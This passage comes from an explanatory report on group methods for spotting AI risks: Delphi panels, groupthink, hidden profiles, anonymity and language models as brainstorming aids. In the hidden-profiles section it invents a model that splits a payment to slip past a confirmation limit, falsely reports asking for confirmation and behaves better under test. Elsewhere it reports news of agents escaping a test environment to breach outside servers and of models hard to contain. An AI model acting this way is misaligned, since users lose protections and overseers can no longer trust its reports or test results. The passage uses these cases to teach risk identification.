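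Many experiments also told panellists the average but left out the reasons, although the 1996 experiment suggests that reasons are what help people correct their mistakes.

Most of the panellists were students, and some questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, were far outside their knowledge. People who are guessing tend to move towards the average, which is itself only an average of guesses. In a 1971 study, Jolson and Rossow gave factual questions to panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Accuracy rose from round to round when the questions were in a panel's own field and fell when they weren't. Experiments with students may therefore underestimate how well a panel of experts could perform.

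Delphi's accuracy may also depend on the kind of prediction. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that Delphi was at least as effective for short-range predictions as for facts people could look up. But a 1975 study found that Delphi did better than discussion on factual questions and worse on forecasts. A 1984 study found that panels got better over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not at predicting whether it would. The 1984 result is discouraging for AI risk, where the main question is often whether a catastrophe will happen.

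On balance, the evidence favours Delphi over an ordinary meeting, provided the panellists know different things and read each other's reasons. The advantage is probably modest, and Rowe and Wright warn that the time and expense of a panel may outweigh it.

### A good estimate of a known risk

Accuracy in these experiments is weak evidence that a panel would find an unknown risk, because the researchers had already written the questions. For example, a student who estimates what share of Americans were over 65 doesn't have to think of asking about age.

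Combining answers also works differently for estimating and for listing risks. If one person guesses 8% and another guesses 16%, their errors may partly cancel, and the average of 12% may be closer to the true figure than either guess. But if only one of five panellists thinks of an attack on the agent's software update, there is nothing to average, and that one answer is enough to put the risk on the list. In a set of estimates, a panellist who differed that much from the other four would be an outlier and would have little effect on the median.

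Van de Ven and Delbecq counted the ideas each method produced, and Delphi came close to NGT. This comparison is more relevant, but it doesn't show how many serious risks a panel would miss.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

In June 2026, Saeri, Noetel and colleagues, mostly based at MIT and the University of Queensland, published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a very large Delphi study. They asked 272 experts about the 24 categories in the AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only the categories they knew about, so the number of experts per category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

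For each category, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future with no extra measures against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

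A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable disaster that is harder to measure, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. These thresholds are far from equal, since $100 billion is about $12 for each person on Earth. An expert who expected $100 billion in losses from fraud and one who expected a million deaths would both have put points under "catastrophic". The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some risks may already cost more than that every year.

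In the business-as-usual future, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. These five had the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
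| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Even with pragmatic steps, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would be misleading because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one disaster could count twice. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The researchers didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from these results.

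The percentages are also means, so a few very high estimates can raise them. The invented first estimates for fake invoices have a median of 10% but a mean of about 15%. Some of the 18 risks might have fallen below 10% if the researchers had used medians.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for general readers, points out that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a fair reason to take the results seriously, but such frameworks usually need defensible estimates, and the paper describes its figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030, but these are hard to compare with the MIT figures because the tournaments used stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million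 deaths.

### Who would suffer and who should act

The experts also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven kinds of organisation or person are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and members of the public affected by AI scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, while companies that supply computing power or data mostly scored 2.

The experts assigned responsibility mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, typically scoring them 4 or 5. Affected members of the public scored 2 or 3. One expert argued that they lack the power to reduce the risks, so giving them responsibility would misplace accountability. Among 14 economic sectors, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

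The split between victims and responsible parties also exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients depend on engineers and regulators. The researchers argue that those industries have binding standards and liability to make the responsible parties act, while AI has few equivalents. They also think competition gives developers a reason to hold back on safety. The ratings don't show which law would help, because nobody asked the experts to compare remedies.

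Agreement was strongest at the extremes. The panel met the researchers' test for consensus 81% of the time when the median vulnerability rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". The test required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and a minimum share to be exactly on it (60% in the main text, 50% in the supplement).

Saeri and colleagues think the disagreements about vulnerability are mainly about facts, and those about responsibility mainly about values. More evidence could show whether banks are exposed to a certain kind of attack, but not whether a cloud provider should be responsible for harm that two customers' AI agents do to each other. The researchers suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve some of the disputes their panel left open.

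### Who answered and who left

The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and other experts' nominations, and 163 completed the survey. They recruited the rest of the panel through professional contacts and a public self-nomination form. Panelists needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

The researchers acknowledge that people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a survey about its risks, and that experts may be especially worried about their own field, which was the only one they rated. Of the panellists who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, although staff at these companies may know about dangers that outsiders can't see.

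The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. Losing 21% of a panel is understandable with such a long questionnaire, but it can change the result even if no one revises their estimate. If the security researcher left the fake-invoice panel after the first round, the median would drop from 10% to 7.5%, and the interquartile range would shrink from 15 points to about 8. The company might mistake the loss of its most worried expert for growing agreement.

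The paper's main text doesn't report how far the AI panel's ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from it whether the experts persuaded each other. The survey also filled in each person's previous answers in advance. This saved busy people a lot of time but made keeping an answer the easiest choice, so any unchanged ratings might reflect either confidence or tiredness.

The panellists did at least see each other's reasons, because the researchers sent out anonymous comments along with charts of the ratings. Some experts argued with these comments, and one objected that others were ignoring how often users deliberately provoke a chatbot into producing toxic content. A large panel produces a lot to read. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues (2021) found no sign that exchanging reasons overloaded groups of up to 19 people, but this panel had 163.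 The researchers running it used AI-generated summaries to help with the reading, which gave a language model some influence over which arguments the experts noticed.

The judgements are also a year old and predate the acceleration in AI progress that Amodei described. The researchers suggest repeating the exercise as AI's abilities change.

### A panel that rated someone else's list

The AI study had no open first round. The experts started with a list of 24 categories, which had not changed by November. The study therefore compares known risks and couldn't test whether the list was complete.

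This was a reasonable choice for a study about priorities, because the researchers wanted experts to rate clearly separate topics. If 272 people had each suggested five risks, someone would have had to sort 1,360 suggestions before the second round.

But an open round would have been valuable, because the researchers asked the panel to rate common ideas when its size made it unusually well suited to finding rare ones. Seven people would probably miss a risk that only one expert in a hundred would think of. If 272 experts wrote their lists independently, at least one would name it about 93% of the time, unless they all shared a blind spot.

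The questionnaire limited what experts could express even about one category on its fixed list, AI welfare. This category covers harm to AI systems that might be capable of suffering, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale applied to an AI system. Experts were instructed to adapt the column on human rights, and several found this difficult. The researchers left the AI welfare ratings out of their main charts and cautioned that low scores didn't mean the risk was unimportant. They noticed the problem because experts could write comments, but a risk missing from the list would have had no question to comment on.

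The order of the list also depended on the question. When all the experts chose the three categories that concerned them most from all 24, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, but it came twentieth by severity. A company that followed only the severity ranking would have put problems like GPT‑4o's sycophancy near the bottom.

A company could get more from a smaller panel by restoring the open round. It could ask 15 outsiders to list risks before showing them any categories, add every new entry to the questionnaire, and leave a blank row in each later round. The final estimates would help it decide what to analyse first, but the first-round lists could matter more, because they might contain a risk nobody at the company had considered.

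### The four methods compared

The table describes the usual form of each method. The times cover the whole process, so Delphi looks slow even though each expert may spend only an hour or two on a round.

| | Brainstorming | NGT | Cindynic approach | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anonymity** | None | The vote is private, and ideas can be unsigned | The analyst knows who said what but can keep it confidential | Panellists don't know who wrote what, though the organiser may |
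| **Exchange of reasons** | Aloud, with criticism held back until later | Aloud, after everyone has written alone | None, unless someone arranges a meeting | In writing, between rounds |
| **Output** | A list of ideas | A list of ideas in order of priority | Tables of deficits and dissonances | Estimates with a spread and reasons, plus a list if the first round is open |
| **Time** | Often under an hour | One and a half to six hours | Weeks of interviews, repeated at later dates | Weeks or months |
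| **Dissent** | People may keep it to themselves | It can lose the vote | The analyst records it, but nobody has to investigate it | It appears in the spread and the reasons, but the median can hide it |

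## Groupthink, rank and anonymity

Delphi organisers hide panellists' names so that nobody has to openly contradict a colleague or manager. This helps when people keep quiet out of fear, but groups also miss risks for other reasons. People use the word "groupthink" for at least four problems: the pattern that the psychologist Irving Janis described, conformity to a majority or a superior, discussion that makes a shared opinion more extreme, and failure to mention what only one member knows. A company that assumes fear is always the cause may hide everyone's name and still not hear about the risk.

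### Janis's theory

Janis set out his theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), after studying how capable advisers had approved some disastrous American policies. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961. About 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the US government landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. Janis also studied the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and later added Watergate.

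According to Janis, groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives realistically. He thought cohesion was the main condition but not enough by itself. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group also hears little outside advice, has a leader who promotes a favourite plan, lacks a settled procedure for comparing options, and consists of people with similar backgrounds. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

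Janis listed eight symptoms. The signs in the second column are invented, for the company with the bill-paying agent.

| Symptom | Possible sign at the company |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | "We've never had a serious incident." |
| Belief in the group's own morality | "We're the careful ones in this industry." |
| Explaining away warnings | "That customer complains about everything." |
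| Stereotypes of outsiders | "Regulators don't understand the technology." |
| Self-censorship | An engineer deletes a question from the agenda before anyone sees it. |
| Illusion of unanimity | The chair treats silence as agreement. |
| Pressure on dissenters | "Do you want this launch to succeed or not?" |
| "Mindguards" | A manager keeps a critical report away from the launch committee. |

The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then an adviser to President Kennedy, showed one of these symptoms before the Bay of Pigs. He opposed the invasion in a memo but said little in the meetings, and later regretted his silence.

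Janis compared the failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. But he knew how every case had ended before he looked for symptoms. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, warns that people tend to judge a decision by its outcome, which the people who made it couldn't have known. If the exiles had won, historians might have praised Kennedy's advisers for their unity.

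### Challenger and the later tests

Many textbooks use the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger as an example of groupthink. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. One executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Thiokol's managers then approved the launch, and all seven astronauts died.

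Moorhead, Ference and Neck argued in a 1991 article that the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger showed most of Janis's conditions and symptoms of groupthink. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers and managers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, had followed the rules for reviewing the damage each time, and had gradually come to treat it as acceptable.

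Vaughan's account fits the long history better, and the final evening looks more like a problem of rank than a wish for harmony. The engineers argued against the launch instead of censoring themselves, and the people with the power to decide overruled them. Anonymity would not have helped the engineers, because they had already raised their objection openly.

More systematic tests of the theory have had mixed results. James Esser's 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found that case studies tended to support Janis more than laboratory experiments did, and that the experiments gave little support to the claim that cohesion is the main cause. In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues rated historians' accounts of government decisions and found that poor procedures and leadership predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not.

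In a 2005 review, Robert Baron argued that the symptoms of groupthink are common in ordinary groups, even those that lack most of the conditions Janis described. If so, a company can't assume it is safe from groupthink because its staff barely know one another. The later work gives managers more reason to change how they run meetings than to worry that their team gets on too well.

### Following the majority or the boss

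Conformity doesn't require a close-knit group. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in each student's group was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with about 37% of these wrong answers. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to roughly 5%. When participants heard the majority but wrote their answers privately, it fell to about 12%.

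Private answers removed most of the conformity. People may follow a majority because they fear disapproval or because they think the majority knows something. Anonymity reduces the fear, but people can still defer to what they think the majority knows, as in the Delphi panel where the security researcher lowered an estimate after seeing everyone else's.

A superior can have the same effect as a majority. In a 1966 experiment by Hofling and colleagues, an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to give it when an observer stopped them. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 complied. Knowing the drug and being able to consult someone seem to have made it easier to refuse, although the two studies differed in other ways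 too.

At an AI company, a junior tester who thinks a result looks odd may have neither advantage. The result may come from a model that nobody understands well, and confidentiality rules may limit whom the tester can ask.

### When discussion strengthens a shared opinion

Polarisation means that discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. Moscovici and Zavalloni showed this in 1969 with French students, who liked President de Gaulle and were somewhat critical of Americans. After discussing each topic in groups, the students liked de Gaulle more and were more critical of Americans.

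One explanation is that people hear new arguments, most of which support the side that most members already favour. Suppose five people lean towards releasing an update, and each knows two arguments for release and one against that nobody else knows. After sharing everything, they all know ten arguments for release and five against. The ratio is the same, but a lead of five arguments can feel much more convincing than a lead of one. People may also shift their views because they want to be at least as committed as their colleagues to a position the group admires.

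Nobody in this example is afraid or hiding anything, so anonymity wouldn't necessarily stop the polarisation. It can also affect people who worry about AI. A panel of researchers who all think a catastrophe likely may leave the meeting thinking it nearly certain. The shift may bring them closer to the truth, but it isn't itself evidence, so a company should check whether the facts that members learned justify it.

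### Three warning signs about one model

The fourth problem is that groups spend their time on what everybody already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the members' combined facts support one answer but each member's own facts support another.

Suppose the company is about to switch its agent to a new AI model. Three people meet to decide. All three know that the model scored well on the company's tests and that trial customers liked it. Each also knows something the others don't:

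- The tester has noticed that the model is more careful when the instructions mention a test.
- The engineer has seen it split a $600 payment into two of $300, which avoided the customer's $500 confirmation limit.
- The support manager has a complaint from a customer whose agent reported asking for confirmation when it hadn't.

Each sign has an innocent explanation, such as a bug, but together they suggest that the model gets around limits, misreports what it has done and behaves better when it detects a test. If so, its good test scores would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

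A made-up example illustrates how much the group loses. Suppose the shared facts alone imply a 1 in 20 chance that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that each sign is four times as likely to appear with a dangerous model as with a safe one, and that the signs are otherwise unrelated. Each sign then multiplies the odds by four.

| Evidence | Odds that the model is dangerous | Probability |
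|---|---|---|
| Shared facts only | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One warning sign | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Two warning signs | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| All three | 64 to 19 | 77% |

If the company rejects any model with more than a 25% chance of being dangerous, the three people, who each estimate 17%, will all vote to release this one. Holding a secret ballot or averaging their estimates would give the same result.

They could still discuss all three warning signs, but this is unlikely. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. Three people can mention the test scores, so the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Only one person can mention each warning sign, so the chance that all three come up is 0.4³, or about 6%. The group could then have a friendly, open discussion of the test scores and approve the model.

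### What experiments on hidden profiles found

Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first such experiment in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, about 18% did.

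In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend more of that time on shared facts, but they did not necessarily bring out more of the facts that only one person knew. Adding five people to the model meeting might therefore only lead to more discussion of the test scores.

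Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two more of its results. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of unique facts the group brought up, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on them (1 would be a perfect match). This suggests that a facilitator should try to get every fact mentioned at least once, even briefly, as happens when people read their lists aloud in turn.

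Sharing facts isn't always enough, because people judge new facts by whether they fit their first opinion. Faulmüller and colleagues estimated in *Beyond group level* that almost half of groups would still fail for this reason if members exchanged every relevant fact.

Knowing what other members prefer can make people in a group decide less well. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of participants solved the problem when they didn't know the other members' preferences, and 28% when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when they had to exchange facts before opinions, compared with 7% when they started with opinions. The facilitator of the model meeting should therefore ask "What have you seen?" well before "Should we release it?"

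Reporting a lone warning sign can also hurt a person's standing in the group. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, participants thought better of a partner who mentioned facts supporting the participants' own preference, and they rated both themselves and the partner as more competent. The support manager who brings up the complaint may look less capable than the tester who repeats the good scores, even if nobody means to be hostile.

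These tasks exaggerate the problem in one way, because researchers design them to mislead participants, and nobody knows how many real decisions about AI contain a hidden profile. But in another way they make it easier, because participants have the relevant facts on a sheet, whereas the engineer would have to remember the split payment from a three-week-old log and realise that it mattered.

### What anonymity does and doesn't change

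Koessler and Schuett list anonymous participation as an advantage of both Delphi and causal mapping. Anonymity can protect an unpopular view, such as a complaint about a manager's mistake.

But it is also useful to know who wrote a comment. "The payment limit doesn't work" deserves more attention when it comes from the engineer who built the limit than from someone who has never used it. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, which Nicholson and colleagues cite, groups shared more information and decided better when members knew who had expertise in what. Anonymity hides that expertise, as well as conflicts of interest, such as when the person who wrote "further testing is unnecessary" will get a bonus if the launch is on time.

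A facilitator can restore some of this by asking people to add the basis for each entry, such as "I read the payment logs" or "I'm guessing". In a small group, that note may identify the author, as may a favourite phrase or a habit of writing in capitals. The facilitator can rewrite every entry in a neutral style, but may lose an important detail.

Anonymity also weakens accountability. Anonymous participants can exaggerate, submit the same complaint repeatedly or attack a rival's project. This matters less when the group is listing risks than when it is making a decision, because missing a risk could do the company much more harm than analysing an exaggerated one. A named person should have to sign the final decision to release a model.

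Hiding names can't make a panel more varied, so it does nothing about blind spots that experts from one school of thought share. The organiser has to deal with those when choosing whom to invite.

Companies often promise "anonymity" without saying from whom.

| Who can't identify the author? | What the author gains | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Less fear of ridicule or a grudge | The facilitator could reveal the name or treat the entry differently because of it |
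| The facilitator | Protection from a careless or biased facilitator | Follow-up questions need a code, and one person could submit several lists |
| The employer | Less risk of dismissal or a bad review | An outside organisation probably has to collect the answers and keep the records |

An online form may hide names from everyone in the room and still leave a record of each person's login with the IT department. That is enough for a tester who fears teasing, but one who fears losing a job needs the employer not to know. An outside firm can run a session without reporting names, so that senior management never finds out who raised a risk even though colleagues can all hear. The company should tell participants exactly who will be able to see their names, and for how long.

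### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Fear of losing one's job became a public issue at OpenAI in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It brought in METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate. About two months later, it fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

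OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's statement that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no specifics. It told the magazine Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It told the US broadcaster NPR that each researcher had broken the policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a research leader's internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

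Korbak, Balesni and Wang dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, explains that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. It says that she later clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

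Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets or personal details, and a company has to be able to discipline someone who mishandles confidential information, even if that person works on safety. But the three have given specific explanations, and OpenAI hasn't publicly answered them in the same detail.

The firings could discourage people from speaking even if OpenAI had good reasons. Employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which behaviour to avoid, so they may avoid more than the rules require. Korbak and colleagues write that policies were still developing during the investigation, and that everyone at OpenAI is now "left guessing where the line is".

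The effect of fear could be greatest for facts that only one person knows. Suppose five engineers have seen a flaw and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one will do so is 97%. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 10%, the chance that someone mentions the flaw falls to 41%. If only one engineer has seen it, the chance falls from 50% to 10%. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence one another, but the example shows why a frightened group may go on discussing well-known risks and miss those that few people have noticed.

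### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

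OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins during training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

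The sources are anonymous to readers but not to Mills, who could check what each person was in a position to know. Readers have to trust that check, and they can't see whether the sources came from many teams or a few, or how many were current employees with direct knowledge of the models. They also can't work out a percentage from "many", since two dozen people could represent most of the relevant researchers or a small group who agree with one another and know the same reporter.

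Other employees have dissented under their own names. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed the July letter calling for slower development, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon.

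### What these cases show about a risk workshop

The cases show that some employees at AI companies have serious doubts and that some will express them openly. They also give employees a reason to consider the risk to their jobs before speaking. But they can't show whether people hold back in internal risk workshops, because outsiders have no record of what people said there.

A leak is ambiguous evidence, because someone may go to a reporter when nobody inside would listen or after managers listened and disagreed. The people who spoke to Axios described debates inside the companies, so at least some of the doubts had already come up there. An employee could also sign a letter about the whole industry with hundreds of colleagues and still be afraid to write, alone, "my manager's test is useless" on a list that the manager will read.

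This concern predates the 2026 disputes. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that in June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other processes have failed. The letter doesn't show how often the signatories' colleagues kept quiet.

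A company could test whether employees censor themselves when they have to give their names. Before a workshop, it could ask 40 employees for lists of risks and choose 20 of them at random to sign theirs. If the unsigned lists contain 18 criticisms of management decisions and the signed lists contain 4, people are probably censoring themselves. If both contain about the same number, fear of being named is probably not the main problem, unless people don't believe that the unsigned lists are anonymous. An outside organisation should run the comparison, since employees who distrust the company will also distrust a form it gives them.

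### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The easiest remedy is to have participants write their first lists without signing them. Unsigned lists don't seem to have been tested experimentally on AI hazards, but several findings suggest they would help. People who write before talking lose fewer ideas, Asch's participants conformed less when they wrote their answers privately, and groups solved more hidden profiles when they exchanged facts before opinions. The facilitator should ask for observations as well as risks. The engineer may not consider one split payment a risk, but would probably list it under "anything odd you've noticed".

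The evidence for having leaders speak last is also fairly good. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some leaders to hold back their own view and encourage others to speak, and the rest to state their preferred solution at the start. Groups with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew one another made little difference. The training changed several things, so we can't credit the result to speaking order alone. The order also won't matter much if a chief executive has already announced the launch date. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they could talk more freely.

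Outside members can improve a group even when they bring no new facts. In a 2009 study by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale, a fourth student joined groups of three from the same fraternity or sorority who were trying to solve a murder mystery. When the newcomer belonged to the same house, 29% of groups found the murderer, compared with 60% when the newcomer came from another house. The groups with outsiders were nevertheless less confident in their answers. A company that chooses a workshop format by asking staff how well each session went might therefore pick the worse one.

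Many companies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, with mixed results. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found in *Uncovering hidden profiles* that groups with an assigned critic made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. They recommend the technique only for teams that already value critical thinking. In a 2006 experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, members who had to argue for different candidates shared more of the facts that only they knew, but their groups did not make better decisions.

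Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues found in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* that three-person groups made more use of unshared facts when one member really did prefer a different candidate. Some of the same researchers later found that disagreement helped even when nobody had started with the right answer. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than an assigned one. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the critic is playing a part.

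A company can't order anyone to be sincere, but it can find people who already disagree. For example, it could ask 30 employees to rate the new model privately, then invite some from each end of the scale to the workshop. The dissenters in these experiments weren't risking their careers, so the company also has to make sure that the invitation doesn't harm anyone's career.

In a premortem, the group imagines that its plan has already failed, and every member explains why. Nicholson and colleagues tested a version of the method on groups choosing whom to hire, and found that it improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. It suits risk identification well, because the answers to a prompt such as "The agent has just emptied a customer's account. What happened?" form a list of hazards. It also gives the engineer a reason to mention the split payment without seeming disloyal.

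Employees also need to know what they may say outside the room. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Before the workshop, the company with the agent could write one page of rules stating which outsiders staff may consult, what information they must remove first and who can approve an exception within a day.

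## Language models as members of the group

A language model has no job to lose by naming a danger, and it can produce a hundred suggestions without waiting for anyone to finish speaking. It also knows nothing about the $600 payment that the engineer saw the agent split in two, unless somebody shows it the log. In the methods described so far, a company could give a model any of these roles:

| Role | Human weakness it might relieve | Weakness it might add |
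|---|---|---|
| Contributor of ideas | People get tired, wait for one another and run out of ideas | Different users get similar, generic ideas |
| Simulated stakeholder or expert | Real ones are busy, expensive or afraid to speak | The answers are typical of such people and may be wrong about the actual ones |
| Assistant that merges and summarises | A facilitator can't read a thousand comments carefully | One bad merge can hide an unusual risk from everybody |

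### GPT-4.1 mini and four AI products

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, February 2026) reports a study that used models in all three roles. The study covered four AI products: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that would match people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. The chatbot is already widely used, while the app is only a concept.

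The researchers used an exercise called a futures wheel. Participants start with the product, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same question about each answer. Six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did this separately for three rounds. The researchers gave each copy a different attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". The copies sorted their consequences into risks and benefits, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, removed duplicate risks. Across 30 runs for each product, the average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. After sorting and removing duplicates, 27 risks remained for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

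The researchers also had 42 experts and 42 laypeople do the exercise alone on a website. Experts without AI help produced 7 to 17 distinct risks per product, while those who could ask an AI for suggestions produced 23 to 32.

Another 170 experts, who didn't know where the model's risks came from, judged 93% of them to be systemic, meaning they could affect society widely. Seven senior specialists judged about 75% to be systemic. For most of the human lists made without AI, the share was between 12% and 43%. However, the prompts had told the model to describe systemic consequences and had defined the term, so its high share isn't surprising. Raters thought the human risks were more likely and more severe than the model's.

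The specialists added 19 risks that the model had missed. One was that a child might tell the toy that someone was hurting them, and the message might never reach a school or the police. Another was that the assisted-dying app might create a grey market in drugs. The specialists also rejected some of the model's entries as too vague or general. One said of data breaches that "it's anything with AI". But another said the list included a few risks "that I never thought about in this way", and several were glad not to start from a blank page.

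Environmental harm was almost entirely missing from the model's output and from trial runs with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's larger GPT-5. The specialists added electronic waste from discarded toys, among other risks. The 21 representative risks published for the companion chatbot include several about overreliance, but none mentions the chatbot flattering its users, which was the problem with GPT‑4o.

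### Good ideas that resemble one another

Other experiments have measured how varied a model's ideas are. The three researchers who tested hybrid brainstorming in 2010 co-wrote *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, July 2026). The paper compares 200 product ideas that students wrote in 2021 with 200 from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. College-age adults rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average was 40% for the students' ideas and 46% for GPT-4's, or 49% when the prompt included examples of good ideas. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas.

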